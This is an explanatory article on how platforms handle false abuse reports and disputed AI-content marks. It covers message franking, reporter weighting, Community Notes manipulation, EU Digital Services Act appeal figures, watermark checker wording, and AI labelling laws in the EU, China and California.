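On an ordinary messaging service, a moderator can compare a reported message with the copy on the company's servers. An end-to-end encrypted service has no readable copy, so someone could invent a threatening message and report a former partner for sending it.

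Facebook faced this problem when it added encrypted "secret conversations" to Messenger. A talk abstract in the Oxford Mathematical Institute's *Seminar series* describes the worry as "Bob forging a report to incriminate Alice". Facebook's answer was message franking, which works like a postmark on a sealed envelope. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) sets out the steps:

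1. Alice's phone picks a random number and uses it to compute a short code, the commitment, from her message. It sends the commitment to Facebook with the encrypted message and hides the random number inside the encrypted part.
2. Facebook uses a secret key to compute a second code, the tag, from the commitment, the names of the sender and recipient, and the time. It forwards everything to Bob.
3. Bob's phone decrypts the message and recomputes the commitment. If the result is wrong, the phone discards the message without showing it.
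4. If Bob reports the message, his phone sends Facebook the text, the random number, the tag and the details from step 2.
5. Facebook recomputes both codes. If they match, the message came from Alice's device.

In symbols:

commitment = HMAC(random number, message)

tag = HMAC(Facebook's key, commitment and context)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a code from a key and some data. If Bob changes a single word, the commitment changes and the tag no longer matches. To invent a message, Bob would have to forge a tag without Facebook's key or find a second message with the same commitment, and there is no known practical way to do either.

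The check in step 3 protects real victims. Without it, Alice could attach a false commitment to a threat, and Bob could read the threat but not report it. In *Fast Message Franking*, Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2019) found this kind of weakness in Facebook's separate method for attachments. The weakness let someone send an offensive image that the recipient could not report.

Franking can also help people who receive unsolicited illegal pictures, as some journalists have. *Outside Looking In* (2022) points out that it lets them show they received the pictures rather than sent them, though not every encrypted service offers franking.

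But the proof ties a message to a device and can't show who was using that device. Facebook's design assumes that phones are free of malware, so if an attacker sends a threat from Alice's hacked phone, the threat gets a valid tag.

#### Missing context

Suppose Bob asks Alice what the villain says at the end of a film, and she replies, "I'm coming to kill you." If Bob reports only the reply, every code matches, because Alice wrote it.

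*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) addresses the problem that reporters can leave out messages without the moderator noticing. Accurate times don't fully prevent misleading reports, because two messages can cross on the way. A reply that seems to mock bad news may come from someone who hadn't yet seen the news.

In their proposal, the platform separately counts the messages each person has sent and received in a two-person conversation. Whenever a phone sends or receives a message, the platform issues a receipt with the current counts, and only the platform's key can produce these receipts. The receipts show a moderator the order of the reported messages, what each person had already received when writing, and how many messages are missing. In the film example, they would show that Alice had received something from Bob that he left out. Alice could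 also report the whole exchange herself, including her own messages, which earlier schemes did not support.

A gap doesn't show what the missing message said, and an honest reporter may have left it out because it was private. The moderator can ask for that message before punishing anyone. Receipts can't show context from a phone call or another app.

A sender could also edit a threat into something harmless before the victim reports it. When Messenger made encryption the default in 2023, it let people edit messages for up to 15 minutes after sending them. Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) explains that the company can see earlier versions of an edited message if someone reports it.

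#### The cost in deniability

Encrypted messaging normally gives people some deniability. Bob can show others what Alice wrote, but he can't prove he didn't invent it. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation under encryption, franking removes this protection against the moderator but keeps it against third parties who lack the moderator's key. Facebook could use its key to make a valid tag for any message, so a tag proves nothing to anyone else. The accused person therefore has to trust Facebook not to fabricate a report.

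*On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) calls franking "secure traceability cloaked in the veneer of abuse reporting", which is too strong for ordinary use because Facebook can read a message only if someone in the conversation reports it. The description fits better if the police or an abusive partner takes the recipient's phone and files the report, because Facebook could then confirm who sent the message.

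### Weighting reporters by their record

Franking doesn't help with public posts, where nobody disputes what the post says. The platform can instead consider how often the reporter has been right before. As an illustration, suppose it gives each reporter this weight:

weight = (reports upheld + 1) / (reports filed + 10)

A new account has a weight of 1/10, or 0.1. Someone who has filed 50 reports, 45 of them upheld, has a weight of 46/60, or 0.77. Because the formula adds 1 to the upheld reports and 10 to the total, a new account's first upheld report raises its weight only to 2/11, or 0.18, instead of earning it full trust.

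This works well against a single liar with a new account. But 40 new accounts have a combined weight of 4, slightly more than five of the experienced reporters. Cutting the starting weight to 0.01 would force an attacker to use 400 accounts, but it would also give almost no weight to a report from a victim who joins the platform to report abuse.

The platform has to discount coordinated reports together, rather than add their weights as if they were independent. For example, it could treat accounts that repeatedly report the same targets within minutes of each other as a single reporter with a weight of 0.1. When Kayser-Bril asked about mass reporting, Facebook said it had "invested significantly in technology to detect accounts that engage in coordinated or automated reporting", but declined to answer precise questions on the record.

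Grouping can also mistake genuine reports for a coordinated attack. Hundreds of people who receive the same scam message may report its sender within minutes. A history of the same accounts reporting the same unrelated people is better evidence of coordination than one sudden burst of reports.

A patient attacker can build a good record by reporting obvious spam. The record is also unreliable if the platform's past decisions were wrong. If a false report gets an innocent account suspended and nobody corrects the mistake, the platform counts the report as upheld and trusts the reporter more next time.

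### Agreement across camps

Community Notes, the X system behind the note on Ro Khanna's photograph, is designed so that the number of votes alone doesn't decide which notes appear. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted a similar system.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model at its core:

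rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The software estimates all these numbers from past ratings. The note's own score, i_n, is what remains after accounting for them, and it has to reach about 0.40 for X to show the note.

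One-sided voting gains little because the product of the viewpoint factors explains most of it. Suppose that every rater has a viewpoint of 0.5 and likes the note, and that 0.8 of each rating is left after subtracting μ and the rater's generosity. The software then needs numbers for which:

i_n + 0.5 × f_n = 0.8

Many pairs of note score (i_n) and viewpoint factor (f_n) fit equally well. The software chooses between them by penalizing large values, and it penalizes note scores five times as heavily as viewpoint factors. The pair with the smallest total penalty is i_n = 0.36 and f_n = 0.89, so the note fails however many like-minded people vote for it. If half the raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and like the note just as much, f_n has to be zero and the score can approach 0.8.

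The number of ratings also matters. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose real ratings would otherwise give it a score of 0.8 needs nine of them to reach 0.40, and one that would otherwise score 0.5 needs 36. This makes low-effort coordinated support less effective, but it also delays good notes. X publishes only 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. About 530,000 unpublished notes met the other main requirements, and a third of them would pass if they kept getting ratings of the same quality.

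#### Faking agreement

An attacker can try to imitate both camps. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings, so an attacker can build up rating histories that make their accounts look politically diverse, then use all of them to support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this using X's public data. The table shows what share of recent notes an attacker could push over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings.

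| Note's score before the attack | With viewpoints the simulated accounts achieved | With more extreme viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7 percent assumes more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts achieved, so 7.0 percent is better supported. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from manipulation. Selvam and colleagues estimate that pushing one note over the threshold costs about $30, mostly for phone numbers to verify ten accounts. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score.

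These results apply only to the core model. X also looks for accounts that tend to rate the same notes and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. After the research, X added a check that recalculates the score using only ratings it had requested from a sample of contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. An attacker can't choose who gets asked, so if X samples 1 percent of contributors, the attack needs about 100 times as many accounts. The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes, don't give a success rate against the complete system.

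Attackers can also suppress accurate notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,750 raters, some of whom were attackers who marked down every helpful note with a particular political leaning. When these attackers made up about 20 percent of raters, none of the helpful notes they targeted appeared, while other notes were unaffected. In some simulations with more biased or polarised raters, about 5 percent was enough to suppress most of the targeted notes.

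X's software ignores raters who agree with the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. In a simulation where bad raters marked down all helpful notes, this filter stopped working once they made up about 12 percent of raters, because their own ratings had begun to decide the outcomes used to judge them. A system that weights abuse reporters by their record could fail in the same way. Across X, 12 percent would be about 138,000 raters, more than most attackers could control, but a much smaller group might dominate the ratings in a less common language.

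Real notes are also unstable. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes, or 30.2 percent, later disappeared. Once a note was visible, it attracted many more ratings, and people who usually disagreed with its author increasingly voted against it. The data can't show whether they voted sincerely or as part of a campaign. The same process can remove a false note about an innocent person, but perhaps only after many people have seen it.

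Laprevotte proposes publishing a note sooner if its ratings are stronger on every measure than those of several notes X has already published. On past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. For notes that X also published, it was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Each note would also have to still qualify after one additional hostile rating. This protection is modest and doesn't cover accounts that fake support from both camps.

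The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommends that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, where people may not rate notes in good faith. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also warns that measuring disagreement on a single scale can marginalise minorities. If two rival parties both despise a small religious group, a false note about that group could win support from both.

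Agreement across camps is therefore best suited to public claims that people can check, not to private facts such as who owns an account.

### Rights for the accused in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives people rights that don't depend on proving who attacked them. Its main rules on reports and appeals are:

- Article 17: A platform that removes or restricts content has to give the user a statement of reasons.
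- Article 20: The user can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision to software alone.
- Article 21: The user can take the dispute to a certified outside body.
- Article 22: Platforms have to give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations that a national regulator has approved.
- Article 23: Platforms have to suspend, after a warning, the processing of reports or complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones.

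Trusted flaggers avoid the problem of the 40 new accounts, because an attacker can't easily create 40 organisations that a regulator will approve. The regulator can also withdraw approval from an organisation that files too many inaccurate reports. Approved organisations can still file incorrect reports, though, and their mistakes may get less scrutiny than a stranger's.

#### How often appeals succeed

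Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the largest platforms' own reports, gives a reversal rate of 39.1 percent for the second half of 2025, ranging from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN.

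Appealing is worthwhile, but these rates don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. They also combine false reports with mistakes by software and moderators, so they can't show how many victims of deliberate false reports got their content back.

In the same half-year, users submitted only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that ended in a decision, 85.5 percent went against the platform.

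That percentage probably exaggerates how often the platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72 percent of them, the user won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. When the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. That figure includes cases where the user wanted someone else's post removed. For removals of the user's own content, it was 52 percent.

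People who have lost a whole account get much less help. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts but received enough material to decide fewer than 150 on their merits. It overturned the suspension in 35 percent of those cases. Its decisions aren't binding, and they took 65 days on average. It doesn't handle disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts, copyright or child sexual abuse material, which leaves out many victims of paid bans and false copyright notices.

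#### How often platforms suspend false reporters

According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the largest platforms used Article 23 only 438 times against people who filed unfounded reports in the second half of 2025. They used it 1,654,304 times against people who filed unfounded complaints about the platforms' decisions, and YouTube accounted for more than nine tenths of those uses. Some platforms may also punish false reporters under their own rules, which these figures wouldn't include.

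The wording of Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, helps explain the low number. Platforms have to consider how many of a person's reports are unfounded, both as a count and as a share of the total. This can catch one account that files 40 false reports, but probably not 40 accounts that file one each. Kayser-Bril predicted in 2021 that the rule would change little, because platforms would treat any report as valid if the sender declared it to be in good faith. The 438 suspensions are consistent with that prediction, though they don't show how many false reports there were.

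Suspensions for unfounded complaints, which are far more common, could also harm innocent people. If a platform keeps wrongly rejecting someone's appeals, their record will look like that of someone who abuses the process.

### Removing first or reviewing first

Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Digital Services Act, told Kayser-Bril that the law gave platforms little incentive to stop "removing first and asking questions later". But staff at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, check every notice before deciding what to do with the content, according to its *EU Notices of Illegal Content*.

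Which order does less harm depends on the kind of report. Let *p* be the chance that a report is correct, *A* the harm from each hour that abusive content stays online, and *B* the harm from each hour that innocent content is missing. Removing first does less harm on average if:

p × A > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (A + B)

Suppose an hour of exposure harms the victim of an intimate picture 20 times as much as an hour's removal harms someone who posted a lawful one. Removing the picture before reviewing the report is then better if more than about 5 percent of such reports are correct. For a claim that a musician's business account is fake, the two harms might be equal, and removing first would be better only if more than half of such claims were correct. A wave of reports from new accounts makes it even less likely that the claim is correct.

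The formula doesn't include the length of the review because a longer review increases both harms equally. In practice, the first hours often matter most, because in that time strangers can copy an intimate picture and a news story can lose most of its readers.

Platforms can also limit the damage by hiding a reported picture at once but leaving the rest of the account open until someone has reviewed the case. If the report is false, the owner has lost one picture for a few hours instead of an account for 65 days or more.

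## Displaying, checking and contesting a mark

A platform can restore a picture it hid by mistake, but it is much harder to reach everyone who was wrongly told that a photograph is AI-generated. The wording of the first result therefore matters a lot.

### How checkers word a match

In August 2026, OpenAI told users of its public checker that a match meant the content "was generated by, or exported from, OpenAI tools". OpenAI has since changed this to "likely processed by an OpenAI tool", and adds that a match doesn't show whether its tools generated the content or only edited it. The newer wording is fairer to people like Ro Khanna, who used AI only to blur some family pictures. Anyone who calls such a photograph "AI-generated" is now claiming more than OpenAI does.

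Google's wording varies between services. The table compares the Gemini chatbot (described in Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*), Google's public SynthID portal (described in Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*) and OpenAI's checker.

| Checker | If it finds a mark | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google's AI created or edited all or part of the content | Google's AI did not create or edit it |
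| SynthID portal | An AI model that uses SynthID likely edited or generated the file | AI may still have made or altered it |
| OpenAI | An OpenAI tool likely processed the file | No conclusion |

Gemini's explanation of a negative result is too strong, because Google says on the same page that a watermark can disappear after many alterations. This could hurt a deepfake victim who truthfully says a picture is fake and then hears that Google's AI had nothing to do with it.

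Gemini can also answer that the result is unclear, for example because an edit was too small to leave a detectable mark. The portal gives only the two answers in the table. According to its FAQ, the system can very rarely find a watermark in a file that never had one, but the user sees only "Watermark detected". Rijo reports that Google says people make a million verification requests a day across its services, so even very rare errors could affect someone every day.

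Other people also tend to drop the word "edited" when they repeat a result. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, wrote that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees that a media file was generated by AI". Google's launch picture may have encouraged this reading. In GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026), the picture's description gives the verdict as "This media was made with Google AI", but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes what seems to be the same screen as "created or edited with Google AI".

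Platforms also use one label for both edited and generated media. With its 2024 label, YouTube tells viewers that sound or visuals "were significantly edited or digitally generated". The word "significantly" should exclude a blurred number plate, but the label covers both a real video with one altered object and a scene that never happened.

The European Union now offers separate icons for content that AI generated and content that AI modified. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that people in user tests noticed and understood the icons better with a word such as "modified" included. Publishers don't have to use these icons, and viewers still can't tell from the word "modified" whether somebody hid a child's face or added a missile strike.

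### Showing what changed

A checker could be more useful to the owner of a lightly edited photograph if it showed which parts had been changed with AI. In 2025, the testers' version of Google's portal could point to marked regions of an image, according to Digital Watch's *SynthID Detector aims to boost transparency in AI content*. The public version identifies the marked segments of a video or sound file, but for an image it reports only whether there is a mark.

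Even a map of where the watermark appears wouldn't always show which parts of a picture were edited. If an editing tool blurs one corner and then marks the whole finished picture, the detector will find the mark everywhere, including in the parts the AI didn't change.

The editing tool can better describe the change, because it has both the original and the result. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies, encourages them to record the type of edit, such as removing an object, in the file's metadata. A checker could then display "AI removed an object" instead of "AI detected", but only while the metadata stays with the file.

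A signed record can reveal more than a watermark. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a checking service for software developers that reports the two separately. The record can give the issuer, the AI model and the time of creation. The watermark result also has fields for the model and time, but they may be empty.

### Who can run the check

Google opened its SynthID portal to everyone on 7 October 2026, after testing it with journalists and other media professionals. The change was smaller than it sounds because anyone could already check images in Gemini, and OpenAI had launched its public checker in May 2026.

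With a public detector, an accused photographer can repeat the accuser's check instead of arguing about a screenshot. But a forger can use it to test whether a forged mark works before showing anyone the picture.

Google limits each Gemini user to about ten image checks in 24 hours. To see how much this helps, suppose that a forger's method works on one picture in 20. Without a detector, the forger has to post a picture and hope. With ten checks, the chance of finding at least one successful forgery on the first day is:

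1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

After a week, or 70 checks, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one picture has passed, and the forger can post only that one. A daily limit therefore works well against attacks that need thousands of answers to refine one picture, but poorly against somebody who only needs to find out which attempt worked. An accused person rarely needs more than a few checks, so the limit hardly affects them.

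Google and OpenAI combine several such restrictions.

| Restriction | Where it applies | Drawback for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Few checks per user | Gemini, the SynthID portal and OpenAI's service for developers | Newsrooms may need more |
| A yes-or-no answer | Images in the SynthID portal, watermarks in OpenAI's service | The answer doesn't show what AI changed |
| A record of uploads | The SynthID portal, for 24 hours | Some loss of privacy |
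| Approved users only | OpenAI's text detector, and Google's portal before October 2026 | The accused has to find someone with access |

Of these, the yes-or-no answer probably protects best against forgers. In experiments on text by Milis and colleagues, forgers gained very little from such answers and a great deal from detailed scores. The map of AI edits that would have helped Khanna might also help a forger. The EU code suggests showing detailed results only to some users, mainly to avoid confusing the public, but this would also keep the details from most forgers.

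Rijo reports that the portal deletes each upload after the check but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The fingerprints could reveal that somebody was testing successive versions of a picture, though a forger who waited a day between attempts might escape notice. OpenAI says it doesn't store checked files unless the law requires it. The EU code's privacy rules tell companies to delete uploads immediately but let them keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse.

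OpenAI also forbids repeated queries to "reverse-engineer, remove, or evade a watermark". Forgery isn't on this list, though reverse-engineering presumably includes learning to copy the mark.

The code guarantees unlimited free checks to some groups, including the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and law enforcement. They need this to do their work, but it makes their accounts valuable to forgers, who could gain more from one stolen newsroom password than from hundreds of ordinary accounts.

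#### The closed text detector

OpenAI has been more cautious with text. It began marking ChatGPT's text in the EU in autumn 2026, but only approved research and academic organisations can apply to use the detector. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson, who was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to check text.

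The error rates are a good reason for caution. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked text. At that setting, a university that checked 1,000 honest essays would falsely accuse about ten students.

A closed detector protects those ten students, because the university can't use it against them. It gives less help to a student whose work another detector has flagged, because the student can't run OpenAI's check as a defense. A clean result wouldn't prove much anyway, because the detector misses a fifth of marked passages, and far more after someone changes a quarter of the words.

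### What an accused person can produce

The best reply to an AI mark on a real photograph is usually an older version of the same picture. The photographer may have the original camera file, which shows the scene before any editing. A picture agency, a newspaper or a stranger may have an earlier copy, as with the Telegram version of the pilot in Kuwait. A copy that someone else published before the dispute is especially convincing, because the photographer can't have made it in response to the accusation. A signed record from the camera can also help, as long as validators still trust the certificate. As with Khanna's photograph, a check that finds no AI mark in the original proves little unless the photographer shows the marked copy beside it.

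Companies that sign the EU code must let people download a digitally signed result with the time of the check and a hash of the checked file. The Intercept's reporters, who got three different answers from Gemini about one picture, could have used such results to show what the detector had reported each time. A photographer could also use the hash to show that an accuser had checked an altered copy instead of the original. But the accuser could get a signed result for the altered copy too, and the signature would prove only what the detector reported.

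#### Records held by the AI company

If someone forges an AI company's watermark on a picture, the company may have the most important evidence. Complete records could show that its models never produced the picture, which would clear the company and any customer the mark identified.

These records can make things worse for a photographer when the mark is genuine. Suppose somebody uploads a news photograph to an AI editor, asks for slightly brighter colours and posts the result. The company's records will contain the brightened version, which seems to confirm that its AI made the picture. The EU code requires such records to cover only what the AI system produced, so they wouldn't include the original photograph. The time of the edit could still help the photographer if a newspaper had printed the picture a day earlier.

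The code makes such records optional, and companies that keep them must delete them once they have served their purpose. Photographers therefore can't count on an AI company to keep the proof, and should keep their own originals.

#### Disputing the result

The help pages of OpenAI and Google explain what a match means but don't describe a way to dispute one. The EU code's closest provision to an appeal requires companies to follow up on "substantiated compliance shortcomings" that outsiders report. Such a report might lead a company to repair its detector, but the code doesn't require the company to publish a correction for the person whose picture the detector flagged.

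Google has corrected errors that Full Fact and Lead Stories found, but a private person with one wrongly flagged photograph might find it harder to get the company's attention.

Europeans may be able to contest a platform's AI label through the complaint procedure in the Digital Services Act. It is unclear how much this would help, because the procedure covers restrictions on content that the platform considers illegal or against its rules, and an AI label often doesn't mean the content is either.

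### What labelling laws cover

The EU, China and California all have laws that make companies mark AI content. These laws deal mainly with missing marks, and only China's rules directly forbid forging them.

| Law | Main starting date | Missing marks | Forged or wrongly applied marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Covered | Companies must make marks reliable, but there is no ban on forging them |
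| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Covered | Malicious forgery and harmful labelling banned |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after a delay | Covered | No ban on forging marks |

#### The European Union

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Freshfields adds that companies following the code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

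Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that the law exempts AI tools from the marking duty if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Correcting grammar is one example, and a small blur in a photograph might also qualify. A company can still mark every picture that leaves its editor, because the exemption only removes the duty to do so.

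The code treats forgery as a design problem. Companies have to test how well their marks resist attackers who copy or modify them, and whether the detector can identify marks that somebody has changed to misrepresent where content came from. They also have to demonstrate low error rates on other content, though the code sets no maximum. These tests could protect innocent people before an attack happens. But Article 50 places duties only on companies that provide AI systems and those who use them professionally, so it gives a victim no claim against a stranger who forges a mark. The victim would have to rely on other laws, such as those on defamation or fraud.

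#### China

China's measures on labelling AI content require both visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to provide tools for doing so. It also forbids harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling, which would cover someone who put a false AI label on a rival's real photograph. The measures leave the penalties to other laws, and the authorities would still have to find out who added the label.

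Chinese platforms also have to use different wording for different levels of evidence. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is. If only the person who posted it says so, the platform calls it possibly AI-generated. If the platform has only found traces of AI, it calls the file suspected AI-generated content.

Viewers can therefore see that some labels are less certain than others, which a single "AI" label wouldn't show them. But the most definite label depends on metadata, so a real photograph with a forged, unsigned AI tag would get that label.

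#### California

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in pictures, video and audio and to offer the public a free detector. An October 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to August 2026 and gave large platforms until January 2027 to show users the records of origin they find.

The Act doesn't punish people who forge marks, but parts of it could help someone wrongly accused. Providers may restrict their detectors in response to demonstrable security risks, which could include forgers testing their work. They must also collect feedback on how well the detectors perform. Where feasible, the hidden mark must include the time the AI system made or altered the content. If the detector shows that time, a photographer who published the picture earlier can prove that the mark is newer than the picture.
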